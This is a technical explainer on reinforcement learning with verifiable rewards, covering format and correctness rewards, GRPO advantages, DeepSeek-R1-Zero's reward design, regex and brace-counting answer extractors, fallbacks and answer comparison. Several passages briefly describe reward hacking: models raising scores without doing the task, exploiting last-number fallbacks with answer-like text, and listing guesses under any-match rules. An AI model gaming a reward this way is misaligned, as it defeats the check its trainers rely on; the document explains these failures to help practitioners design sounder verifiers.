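# Format rewards and rule-based answer extraction in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

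## Format rewards and correctness rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores that a program computes by checking the model's outputs. It suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result, programming exercises with test cases, and logic puzzles. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method at the time, scores outputs with a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* kept that method's training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

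The correctness reward, which some papers call the accuracy reward, is the part of the score that depends on whether the answer matches a reference. Many recipes add a format reward, which depends only on whether the output has a required structure, such as a final answer between two tags. *ReSyn* (2026) briefly describes RLVR as relying mainly on a binary correctness score, with a format reward "sometimes also added". The correctness reward also depends on format, because a program cannot check an answer that it cannot find. Adding a format reward therefore strengthens an incentive that the correctness reward already partly provides.

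### One prompt through the training loop

In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines a few given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The TinyZero project trained a model on this game. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes the project in its survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Oumi (2025), an open-source training library, distributes a lightly modified copy of TinyZero's prompt. One sample in the data has the numbers 79 and 8 and the target 87.

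Training begins with a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for each problem's numbers. The template describes an assistant that reasons before answering. The instructions are to write an equation that uses each number only once, with the reasoning inside think tags and the final equation inside answer tags. The template includes an example of a finished answer and ends with an opening think tag, so the model's output starts inside the reasoning section.

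The model then generates a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. The scoring code, also in Oumi (2025), searches the last line of each rollout for answer tags and keeps the content of the last pair. If it finds no tags, the score is 0. Otherwise, the code extracts the numbers from the equation, checks that they are exactly the numbers in the puzzle, evaluates the equation and accepts a result within 0.00001 of the target. An invented group of four rollouts would be scored as follows.

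| Rollout | Last line | What the program finds | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 + 8, in answer tags | right numbers, value 87 | 1 |
| 2 | 79 − 8, in answer tags | right numbers, value 71 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 + 7, in answer tags | numbers that the puzzle did not supply | 0 |
| 4 | "The equation is 79 + 8", no tags | no answer | 0 |

The function also has a setting for partial credit, which rollouts 2 and 3 would receive because the program could read their answers. The setting is 0 by default, and changing it to 0.1 gives the common scheme of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0.

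A human marker would accept rollout 4. Searching the whole text for an equation that works fails as a remedy because reasoning text is full of candidates that the model tries and drops, and the program cannot identify which one is the final answer. Worse, the search would reward any rollout that listed enough equations, whether or not it ended on the right one. A fixed place for the answer limits each rollout to one attempt. The place need not be a pair of tags. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier took the last number in the output.

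In the last step, the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The loop then starts again with new prompts.

### From scores to advantages

How strongly each rollout pulls on the model depends on the algorithm. The one behind most of the work on format rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate value model, usually about as large as the language model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average of the group as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

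$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale, so even a small format reward can have a large effect when it is the only part of the reward that differs within a group.

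In the Countdown group the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so rollout 1 gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. Rollout 4 has correct arithmetic but is missing its tags, and the update discourages all of it as strongly as it discourages the wrong sum in rollout 2. Other rollouts that pair the same arithmetic with proper tags push the other way, so over many groups the tags should be what separates rewarded rollouts from unrewarded ones. Until then, updates that penalize missing tags can also discourage correct arithmetic.

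Suppose now that all four rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, which is why implementations put a small floor under it, as in *OR Else* (2026). All four advantages are then 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all four rollouts succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases "zero-variance prompts". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that if a model cannot produce even one correct rollout at the start of training, reinforcement learning has no signal with which to improve it.

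Such groups are common, but their frequency depends heavily on the task. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, 60.7% of the prompt groups in one run were all correct or all wrong. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which is about judging image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had no variance in reward. Each figure comes from a single project, so neither should be treated as a typical rate.

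The standard remedy is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with both correct and wrong rollouts. When *DAPO* added it as the last of several changes, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 42% to 50%. *MR-IQA-2* also got better results with dynamic sampling, but the method needed 1.866 times as many rollouts and made each pass through the data about 40% longer, and the team went back to plain GRPO.

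A format reward can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, but that signal concerns only format. If two of four wrong answers use the required format and receive a format reward of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every rollout uses the format, the reward adds the same constant to each score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Under GRPO, a format reward therefore has an effect only while the rollouts in a group differ in format. Dynamic sampling as *DAPO* defines it would filter out the all-wrong group despite its differences in format, because the filter counts only correct answers.

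### The reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most later work copies or disputes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the related model R1 "quite influential", and a peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* later that year (Nature Asia, 2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage of training on example answers. This approach is called zero RL. DeepSeek hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might narrow what the model explores. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

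Format is a problem in zero RL because a base model has only learned to continue text and may not answer a question. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models tested. DeepSeek's template raised the rate for the Llama and DeepSeek models. Qwen2.5 models, which most replications use, answered every time without a template. A replication on Qwen2.5 therefore starts from a model that already behaves much more like a trained assistant than DeepSeek's base model did, so it is weak evidence of how much DeepSeek's model had to be taught.

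DeepSeek's template asks for the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags. The reward is a sum of two terms:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The first term is the correctness reward. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a specified form, such as in a box, and it earns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler runs the submitted code against test cases. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning inside think tags. The revised text of the paper gives the two terms equal weight. The format term is easy to miss because the introduction says the reward depends solely on the correctness of the final answer, and only the section on reward design mentions format.

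Giving the format and correctness rewards equal weight can prevent a correct answer from contributing to training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which follows DeepSeek's design, sets the format reward to 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. With correctness scored the same way, a correct rollout with think tags scores 2, a wrong one without them scores 0, and both a correct rollout without tags and a wrong one with tags score 1. In a group containing one of each of these four rollouts, the mean is 1, so the two that score 1 get an advantage of 0. The correct answer without tags therefore contributes nothing to the update, even though the verifier could parse it. This example doesn't show how often such ties occurred in DeepSeek's run, and they become rare once nearly all rollouts have the tags.

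DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training used both the format reward and the correctness reward throughout, so this increase does not show how much the format reward contributed.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for scoring reasoning tasks with rules instead of neural reward models. It had observed reward hacking in large-scale training with neural reward models, where the language model finds ways to raise the score without doing the task. Retraining the reward model would also take a great deal of computation and complicate the pipeline. DeepSeek's experience makes the first reason more credible, since it had trained a neural reward model for *DeepSeekMath* less than a year earlier. For R1 itself, DeepSeek did use reward models on general prompts such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps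 of the final training stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, run by another laboratory, adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave worse results on GSM8K than using the verifiable reward alone. In the same experiments, however, average scores across a wider set of tests usually fell as training on a purely rule-based reward moved the model further from its starting point.

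### What a format rule is for

A format rule can make answers parseable by the verifier, separate the reasoning from the answer for users, or make the model stop cleanly. Published format rewards often combine these purposes under one name, though each needs a different check.

Training requires answers that a program can read. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, has the model put its reasoning between think tags and its answer in a box so that a program can check the result. It is less clear whether readability needs its own reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) read the answer from answer tags, gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else, and added no format reward. With its prompt, the base model already produced well-formed outputs with high probability, and it quickly settled into the format early in training. This fits the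 arithmetic above, since an unreadable answer already scores 0, but it depends on a base model that produces the format at least sometimes and gets some of those answers right. *DAPO* made answers easier to read by changing the questions, using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

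A verifier that looks for a boxed answer can find it with or without think tags. DeepSeek said it used the tags to mark off the thought process for interpretability and later analysis. Separating the reasoning from the answer also helped in training R1, because the reward model for helpfulness judged only the final summary, while the one for harmlessness judged the whole response. Even with a format reward for using the tags, the reasoning could be hard to read, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single response. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

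Generation ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. In the second case the text breaks off, often before any answer. *Tulu 3* gave responses without the token a penalty of −10, as large as its reward for a correct answer. Reasoning models produce much longer outputs, and a fixed penalty does harm there because it punishes sound reasoning for its length alone. When *DAPO* stopped training on truncated rollouts, AIME accuracy rose from 30% to 36%. It later added a graded penalty, which was zero up to 16,384 tokens and grew steadily to −1 at 20,480. The correctness reward was 1 or −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scored 0.5, still far above any wrong answer.

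## Writing the rule that extracts the answer

The extractor is the code that finds the final answer in a rollout. Most extractors use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. A mistake in a pattern usually makes the extractor return the wrong text, or nothing, without an error message, so training continues with the wrong scores.

### How a pattern finds an answer

A first attempt at reading an answer between tags might use this pattern:

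```python
r"<answer>(.*)</answer>"
```

In the pattern `<answer>(.*)</answer>`, the tags match themselves, the dot matches any character except a line break, the star repeats the dot zero or more times, and the parentheses mark the part to return. Kuchling's *Regular Expression HOWTO*, an introduction in Python's documentation, explains that the star is greedy: the matching engine repeats as often as it can, then backs up until the rest of the pattern fits. Here it runs to the end of the line and backs up to the last closing tag. On a line that reads `<answer>10</answer> or <answer>12</answer>`, the result is `10</answer> or <answer>12`, which no reference answer will match.

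A question mark after the star makes the repetition non-greedy, so it matches as few characters as possible. The tutorial *Greedy vs. Non-greedy* runs both kinds on a line of HTML. The greedy pattern matches all 33 characters, while the non-greedy one stops after the first tag, at character 4. With `(.*?)` in the pattern above, the search finds 10 and then 12 as separate answers. But a non-greedy match still begins at the leftmost opening tag. If the model opens a second tag before closing the first, as in `<answer>10, no, <answer>12</answer>`, the extractor returns `10, no, <answer>12`.

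Neither version matches across line breaks, so a model that puts the tags and the equation on separate lines gets no match. Python's `re.DOTALL` flag lets the dot match line breaks, but with a greedy star, one match can then run from an opening tag early in the reasoning to the last closing tag in the output.

The extracted answer depends on which function the rule uses. In Python, `re.search` returns the first match, while `re.findall` and `re.finditer` return all of them, so the programmer can choose which one counts. `re.match` looks only at the start of the string and would miss any answer that follows reasoning.

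An unescaped backslash in the pattern can make every rollout score 0 without raising an error. Many mathematics prompts ask for the answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box. In a regular expression, `\b` means a word boundary, so the pattern `r"\boxed"` matches words starting with "oxed" instead of the command. The correct pattern is `r"\\boxed\{"`, where the r prefix tells Python to leave backslashes alone.

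The word boundary is useful for multiple-choice answers. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, uses `\b([A-D])\b` to accept only standalone letters, so the first letters of "All" and "Backward" do not count as answers. The pattern would still accept the article in "A cube has six faces". *SpatialViz-Bench* reduces that risk by first keeping only the text after a marker such as "Answer:".

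Anchoring ties a match to a position. Adding `\s*$` after the closing tag requires the output to end there, apart from white space. However, the anchor can make a non-greedy match run past the first closing tag. In the line with two answers, the match begins at the first opening tag and has to reach the end of the line, so it again returns `10</answer> or <answer>12`. It is safer to find all the tag pairs first and then check what follows the last one. An end anchor also fails if the decoded text still contains the model's end-of-sequence marker. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown*, a reward function for the Countdown puzzle, removes that marker before it searches.

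### Searching only the end of the output

The TinyZero extractor, in Oumi's copy, comes down to three steps. In condensed form:

```python
last_line = output.split("\n")[-1]
found = re.findall(r"<answer>(.*?)</answer>", last_line)
answer = found[-1].strip() if found else None
```

The first line splits the output at its line breaks and keeps the last piece. This excludes equations that the model tried in tags on earlier lines, and any example that it copied there from the prompt. But if the model emits a line break after the closing tag, the last piece is an empty string and a correct equation counts as no answer. Calling `output.rstrip()` first fixes that case, but the extractor still misses the equation if the model adds a closing remark on a new line.

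The second line of code uses the non-greedy pattern. It doesn't need `re.DOTALL` because it searches a single line of text, but an equation spread over several lines loses its opening tag and can't be extracted. The third line of code takes the last pair of tags. If that pair is empty, the result is an empty string, which the scoring function treats as a readable wrong answer because it checks only for `None`. Empty tags will therefore earn partial credit if readable wrong answers do.

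PyTorch's extractor for the same puzzle works the opposite way in nearly every respect. It searches the whole string, lets the dot match line breaks, takes the first pair of tags and treats an empty pair as no answer. A rollout that quotes an example in its reasoning and then answers correctly on its last line succeeds with the TinyZero rule but fails with PyTorch's. A correct rollout that ends with a line break fails with the TinyZero rule but succeeds with PyTorch's. Results from two Countdown projects may therefore differ only because of their extractors.

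Other extractors search only a fixed number of characters at the end of the response. XTuner, an open-source training library, searches the last 300 characters for GSM8K answers, partly because matching on very long strings can be slow. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), a version of the *DAPO* verifier, uses the same window. The reason given in a code comment is that the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has 159 characters. An optional strict mode then cuts the text to the last 100 characters, so it would always mark a 159-character answer wrong.

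Cutting the response at a structural boundary avoids having to guess how much text to search. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applies its parser only to the text after the model's reasoning, so the parser can't extract a candidate answer that the model tried and dropped while reasoning. This works only if the model closes its reasoning section properly.

### Boxes and nested braces

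The obvious pattern for a boxed answer is:

```python
r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}"
```

The class `[^{}]` matches any character except a brace. The pattern therefore matches `\boxed{42}` but fails on `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the LaTeX for a boxed one half. After the first opening brace, it matches `\frac`, but the next character is another opening brace instead of the required closing one. Backtracking doesn't find a match either, so the pattern fails even though the box is well formed.

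In training, the errors would fall mainly on answers with fractions, roots and other notation that needs braces. The model would lose reward on those problems even when it solved them correctly, or would learn to write fractions without braces, as in 1/2, if the comparison step accepts that form. An extractor that takes the last match can also return an intermediate value as the answer. If a rollout boxes an intermediate 3 and then boxes the final fraction, the only match is the 3, and the extractor returns it with no sign of an error.

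Replacing the class with a dot does not solve the problem. The non-greedy `\\boxed\{(.*?)\}` stops at the first closing brace and returns `\frac{1`. The greedy version works if no braces follow the box, but on `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}, since \frac{3}{6} reduces` it returns everything up to the 6. A longer pattern can allow for nested braces, but in Python's standard library the programmer has to write out each level. Kuchling advises that ordinary code may be easier to understand than a very complicated expression.

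The ordinary code in this case counts braces. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a strict version, condensed here:

```python
def extract_boxed(output):
    opens = [m.end() for m in re.finditer(r"\\boxed\{", output)]
    if len(opens) != 1:
        return None
    start, depth = opens[0], 1
    for pos in range(start, len(output)):
        if output[pos] == "{":
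            depth += 1
        elif output[pos] == "}":
            depth -= 1
        if depth == 0:
            return output[start:pos].strip() or None
    return None
```

The function first lists the positions just after each `\boxed{`. If the output has no box, or more than one, it returns `None`. Otherwise it starts with a depth of 1, for the brace already open, adds 1 at each opening brace and subtracts 1 at each closing brace. On `\frac{1}{2}}` the depth goes 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The box closes when the depth reaches 0, and the function returns the text inside it, or `None` if the box is empty. If the output breaks off inside the box, the depth never reaches 0 and the last line returns `None`.

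Counting braces works at any depth of nesting, except that it can fail when an answer contains an unpaired brace as a symbol, as in the LaTeX for some functions defined by cases.

### Outputs with more than one answer

Brace counting finds where a box ends but doesn't determine which box to use. Suppose the reference answer is 12 and three rollouts each contain several boxes. In one, the model boxes 10 and then corrects it to 12. In the other two, it boxes the same three candidates in opposite orders without choosing one.

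| Rule | Corrects 10 to 12 | Lists 10, 11, 12 | Lists 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 10, wrong | 10, wrong | 12, correct |
| Last match | 12, correct | 12, correct | 10, wrong |
| Exactly one | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Any match | correct | correct | correct |

An any-match rule, which accepts a response if any answer in it is correct, rewards the model for listing several guesses. Suppose the model's best guess is right 40% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. The model is marked correct 40% of the time if it gives only its best guess and 70% of the time if it lists all three, so training pushes it toward lists.

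If a model boxes an answer and then corrects it, a first-match rule scores the answer it abandoned. Training could then teach the model to wait until the end to box its answer, which is harmless. But it could also do harm by teaching the model to stop revising, because the reward does not distinguish between the two behaviors.

Under a last-match rule, a model that boxes a wrong answer and then boxes the right one gets full credit. Listing several boxed answers neither helps nor hurts, because a list that ends with the model's best guess scores the same as that guess alone. The exactly-one rule discourages both boxed corrections and lists, but the model can still correct itself in its reasoning outside a box. The rule also rejects a response that boxes the same correct answer twice, once at the end of the reasoning and again in a summary. Applying the rule only to the text after the reasoning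 would prevent most of these rejections, and so would accepting several boxes with identical contents.

These predictions follow from the scores, not from a training experiment that compared the four rules. Extraction rules vary in practice. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box, and gives revised answers as the reason. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a mixed rule for multiple-choice answers. It takes the last match after the word "answer", but accepts a weaker cue, such as a letter in braces or between asterisks, only if there is exactly one match. The stricter condition for weaker cues is sensible, since a letter could be bold for many reasons. Both papers use their rules to evaluate models, so the rules cannot change what a model learns to write.

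Rules that look only for boxes fail when the answer is not in a box. The documentation in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* includes a solution that uses boxes to denote a mathematical operation. It has boxes around 11, 20 and 12, then gives the answer, 6, in plain text, with a note that the answer is unboxed to avoid confusion. A last-match rule returns 12, and an exactly-one rule returns nothing. A rule that searches the text around the word "answer" correctly returns 6.

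### Strict extraction and the last-number fallback

Cases like that one are the reason to add a fallback, a second rule that runs when the first finds nothing. The usual fallback takes the last number in the text. *Tulu 3* used this as the main rule for GSM8K, and XTuner offers it as a "flexible" mode alongside a strict mode that requires four hash signs before the number.

A rule that extracts the last number in a response can reject a correct answer because of punctuation. XTuner's pattern matches any run of digits, full stops and commas. From "The total is 42." it extracts `42.`, which then fails a string comparison with the reference answer, 42. From "It is 42 dollars, as required." it extracts only the comma, because the code skips a lone full stop but not a lone comma. The strict mode removes commas, but it would also keep the full stop in `#### 42.` and reject the answer.

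Verma argues against using any fallback. A rule that takes the last number finds one in nearly every output, so its parse rate (the share of outputs from which it extracts an answer) is close to 100%, but many of those numbers may be intermediate results. A strict rule has a lower parse rate because it rejects malformed or unfinished outputs, which makes those failures visible. Verma adds that when the reward is based on a guess at the answer, a model can exploit it by producing text that looks like an answer.

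Models that already follow instructions well rarely need a fallback, and most of the evidence comes from such models. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice testing, over 95% of outputs from most models matched the first of several patterns. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trains models to solve several problems in one output. Its last-resort extraction stage, which assigns boxes to problems by their order, recovers answers from about 1% of completions and can go wrong when the model boxes intermediate results.

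A base model at the start of zero RL may rarely box its answers, in which case strict extraction leaves most groups without a training signal. A fallback that accepts unboxed answers lets the model earn rewards for correct answers from the first step. But it also gives a boxed 12 and an unboxed 12 the same score, which removes the incentive that strict extraction creates to use the box. Teaching the model to box its answers while keeping the fallback therefore requires a separate format reward.

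inclusionAI, in the code for its training system AReaL, turns the last-number rule off for the model's output and on for the reference solution. This makes sense because someone wrote the reference solution to reach a known answer, while a number at the end of a model's output may be anything.

Some libraries fall back less visibly. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the widely used checking library Math-Verify tries patterns from the most specific to the most general. For each pattern, it starts with the last match and works backwards, returning the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression. It can therefore return an earlier match if it cannot convert the last one. Anyone who wants strict behaviour from such a library has to restrict its patterns.

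Two ways of handling missing or unreadable answers in evaluation would be harmful in training. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* excludes outputs that its parser cannot read. Excluding such rollouts from a GRPO group would remove any penalty for unreadable text. *ABCD* picks a random option when a model gives no answer. With ten options, that would reward one in ten of these rollouts on average.

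### Truncated outputs, copied tags and trailing text

Truncation is the most common reason for a missing answer in some projects. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* recovered a readable answer from 99.2% of completions, and most of the remaining 0.8% had run out of tokens before the last box. In Verma's first Countdown run, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout, so every group failed uniformly. A limit of 1,024 tokens truncated only about 3% of rollouts. When the reward is flat, Verma advises checking first whether the rollouts finish, and then whether the extractor finds anything in them, before changing the algorithm.

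Fallbacks are least reliable on truncated text, because the last number in an unfinished calculation is almost always an intermediate one. Verma ran into this in an evaluation when the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached the box, and the fallback picked a number out of the reasoning. Generation software normally reports whether an output stopped by itself or hit the limit. The reward function can use this to skip the fallback on truncated rollouts and log them separately from malformed ones.

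A rollout may also end while the model is revising its answer, leaving one complete box and part of a second. A last-match pattern skips the unfinished box and returns the answer the model had just rejected. The box function in NVIDIA's code avoids this by finding the last opening of a box and returning `None` if that box never closes.

Prompts often contain the tags that the extractor looks for. The template in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Guided-RLVR*, contains an empty pair of answer tags in its instructions, then an example with dots between the tags. If the reward function receives the prompt and the rollout as one string, a first-match rule always matches the empty pair. This error is obvious from the training curve because no rollout succeeds. The error is harder to notice with a last-match rule, which works whenever the model uses the tags. When the model leaves them out, the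 rule returns the dots from the prompt and counts the rollout as readable.

Passing only the generated text to the extractor fixes this, and printing the extractor's input shows whether it contains anything else. PyTorch's Countdown code keeps only the last message when it receives a conversation, but in plain-text mode it searches a field named "full", which, judging by its name, may include the prompt.

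The rule's writer must also decide how to treat text after the closing tag. The TinyZero rule accepts a remark on the same line as the answer but discards the answer if the remark starts a new line, which is probably unintentional. Yang and colleagues use a regular expression to read the answer between the tags and penalize extra text after them separately, in the format reward. A rollout with extra text can therefore still earn the correctness reward.

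### A test set to run before training

All of these failures show up on short invented outputs, which take seconds to check. The table below shows what four extractors return on nine such outputs: the TinyZero rule, the simple box pattern with the last match, Verma's function, and a pattern that takes the last number in the text, matching digits with an optional decimal part. The outputs are shown with boxes, but for the TinyZero column a pair of answer tags replaces each box. The "Wanted" column assumes that the model may correct itself but may not list candidate answers.

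| | Output | Wanted | TinyZero | Simple box | Verma | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `3 × 4 = \boxed{12}` | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | `The chance is \boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.` | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | none | `\frac{1}{2}` | 2 |
| 3 | `\boxed{10}. No, I missed a row: \boxed{12}` | 12 | 12 | 12 | none | 12 |
| 4 | `It is \boxed{10}, \boxed{11} or \boxed{12}.` | none | 12 | 12 | none | 12 |
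| 5 | `3 rows of 4 seats, so 3 × 4 =` (cut off) | none | none | none | none | 4 |
| 6 | `\boxed{10}. No, I missed a row: \boxed{1` (cut off) | none | 10 | 10 | none | 1 |
| 7 | `\boxed{12}`, then a new line: `I checked it in 2 ways.` | 12 | none | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | `I must use \boxed{}. The total is \boxed{12}.` | 12 | 12 | 12 | none | 12 |
| 9 | `The answer is \boxed{}.` | none | empty string | empty string | none | none |

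The last-number rule returns a result for eight of the nine outputs, but only three of the eight are right. Verma's function returns an answer for three outputs and is right each time, but it rejects outputs 3 and 8, which each contain a usable answer. A high parse rate on its own is therefore poor evidence that an extractor works. These outputs are deliberately awkward, so the counts do not estimate error rates in a real run.

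A last-match rule accepts both the correction in output 3 and the list in output 4, while an exactly-one rule rejects both. No rule based only on the number and order of the boxes can accept the correction and reject the list, so the designer has to choose which error to tolerate. A last-box rule with brace counting, as in NVIDIA's box function, handles outputs 3, 6 and 8 as wanted but accepts the list in output 4. It also returns an empty string for output 9, which one extra line of code can turn into `None`.

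In code, the test set is a list of outputs with the result that each should give:

```python
cases = [
    (r"3 × 4 = \boxed{12}", "12"),
    (r"The chance is \boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.", r"\frac{1}{2}"),
    (r"3 rows of 4 seats, so 3 × 4 =", None),
    (r"The answer is \boxed{}.", None),
]
for output, wanted in cases:
    result = extract_boxed(output)
    assert result == wanted, (output, result, wanted)
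```

The r prefix is needed here too, because without it Python reads the `\b` in `\boxed` as a backspace character and the test checks a string that no model would write. Output 7 needs a real line break, so it is written as an ordinary string with `\n` for the break and a doubled backslash before `boxed`.

Invented outputs cover only the failures that someone has thought of. Before a long run, it also helps to sample a few dozen rollouts from the starting model, with the real prompt and length limit, and read each one beside the extractor's result. *Probing Memes in LLMs* checked its least certain matches, those found without a cue such as "answer", one by one and found no errors. Any rollout that the extractor misreads can then go into the test set, so that a later change to the pattern does not bring the error back.

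## Comparing the extracted answer with the reference

Once the extractor returns an answer, the verifier checks whether it means the same as the reference. The simplest method is to compare the two strings character by character, but this rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Rejecting a correct answer is called a false negative. Looser comparisons remove false negatives but can add false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

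*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies 31 kinds of correct answers that one rule-based verifier rejected. Most of the pairs below come from that paper, but the pair of angles comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Reference | Model's answer | What the program must do to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | evaluate both as numbers |
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | do algebra |
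| 600/7 | 85.71 | allow for rounding |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | ignore the unit |
| π/4 | 45° | convert the unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | turn the inequality into an interval |
| (6,3), (9,3) | (9,3), (6,3) | ignore the order of the pairs, but not the order within each pair |

The fourth and fifth rows conflict. A program that deletes degree signs accepts 18.8 but compares 45 with π/4, which is about 0.785.

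### From string matching to algebra

Normalisation rewrites both strings into a common form before comparing them. It might delete spaces, replace `\dfrac` with `\frac` and drop a leading "x =". Each variation needs its own rule, so the lists of rules grow long. inclusionAI's answer parser has a hand-written list of unit words that includes "mph", "sq m" and "monkey". Deleting units makes "3 hours" match "3 minutes", but it still doesn't match "180 minutes". The reward function in Fireworks AI's *Math Evaluation* gives users one setting for ignoring units and another for numeric tolerance.

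A numeric tolerance accepts any answer close enough to the reference. The rounded value 85.71 differs from 600/7 by about 0.005%, so a narrow tolerance is enough. A tolerance of 1% would accept everything from 84.86 to 86.57, and would also accept 1,009 for a counting problem whose answer is 1,000. Allowing a tolerance only on problems that require a rounded answer is safer.

Symbolic comparison parses both answers into algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. A verifier can try the cheap tests first:

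```python
def matches(answer, reference):
    if clean(answer) == clean(reference):
        return True
    a, r = to_number(answer), to_number(reference)
    if a is not None and r is not None:
        return math.isclose(a, r, rel_tol=1e-9)
    a, r = to_algebra(answer), to_algebra(reference)
    if a is None or r is None:
        return False
    return sympy.simplify(a - r) == 0
```

`clean`, `to_number` and `to_algebra` stand for the project's own parsing functions. The answers 1/2 and 0.5 fail the string test but pass the numeric test. The two fractions in p reach the last line. Sets and intervals need separate code because subtraction doesn't work for them.

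Hugging Face's Math-Verify converts answers into objects of SymPy, a Python algebra library. An example on Math-Verify's repository page compares the answer {1,2,3,4} with a reference written as the union of {1,3} and {2,4}. According to a comment in the example, swapping the reference and the answer can change the result.

The string (1, 2) can mean an open interval, a point or a list of two solutions. Order matters for the point but not for the list. The evaluator from HKUST NLP treats {1,2} and {2,1} as equal when the caller turns on set comparison. If the training set stores the type of each answer, the verifier can apply the right comparison.

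The reference can also cause errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing the reference directly can alter the expression, and that Math-Verify may misjudge problems with several answers. Passing each reference through the verifier as if it were a model's answer is worthwhile before training, because if a reference fails, even an exact copy of it would earn no reward. Results can also change with Math-Verify's version, so two runs are comparable only if they use the same one. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.8.0 changed how the library handles boxes with units, percentages or several values.

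### How often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured recall, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, for three rule-based verifiers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label the models' answers. On 1,000 examples that two people also labelled, GPT-4o agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The table gives recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, including those from a later test on general science questions.

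| Training set | verl (mostly string matching) | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

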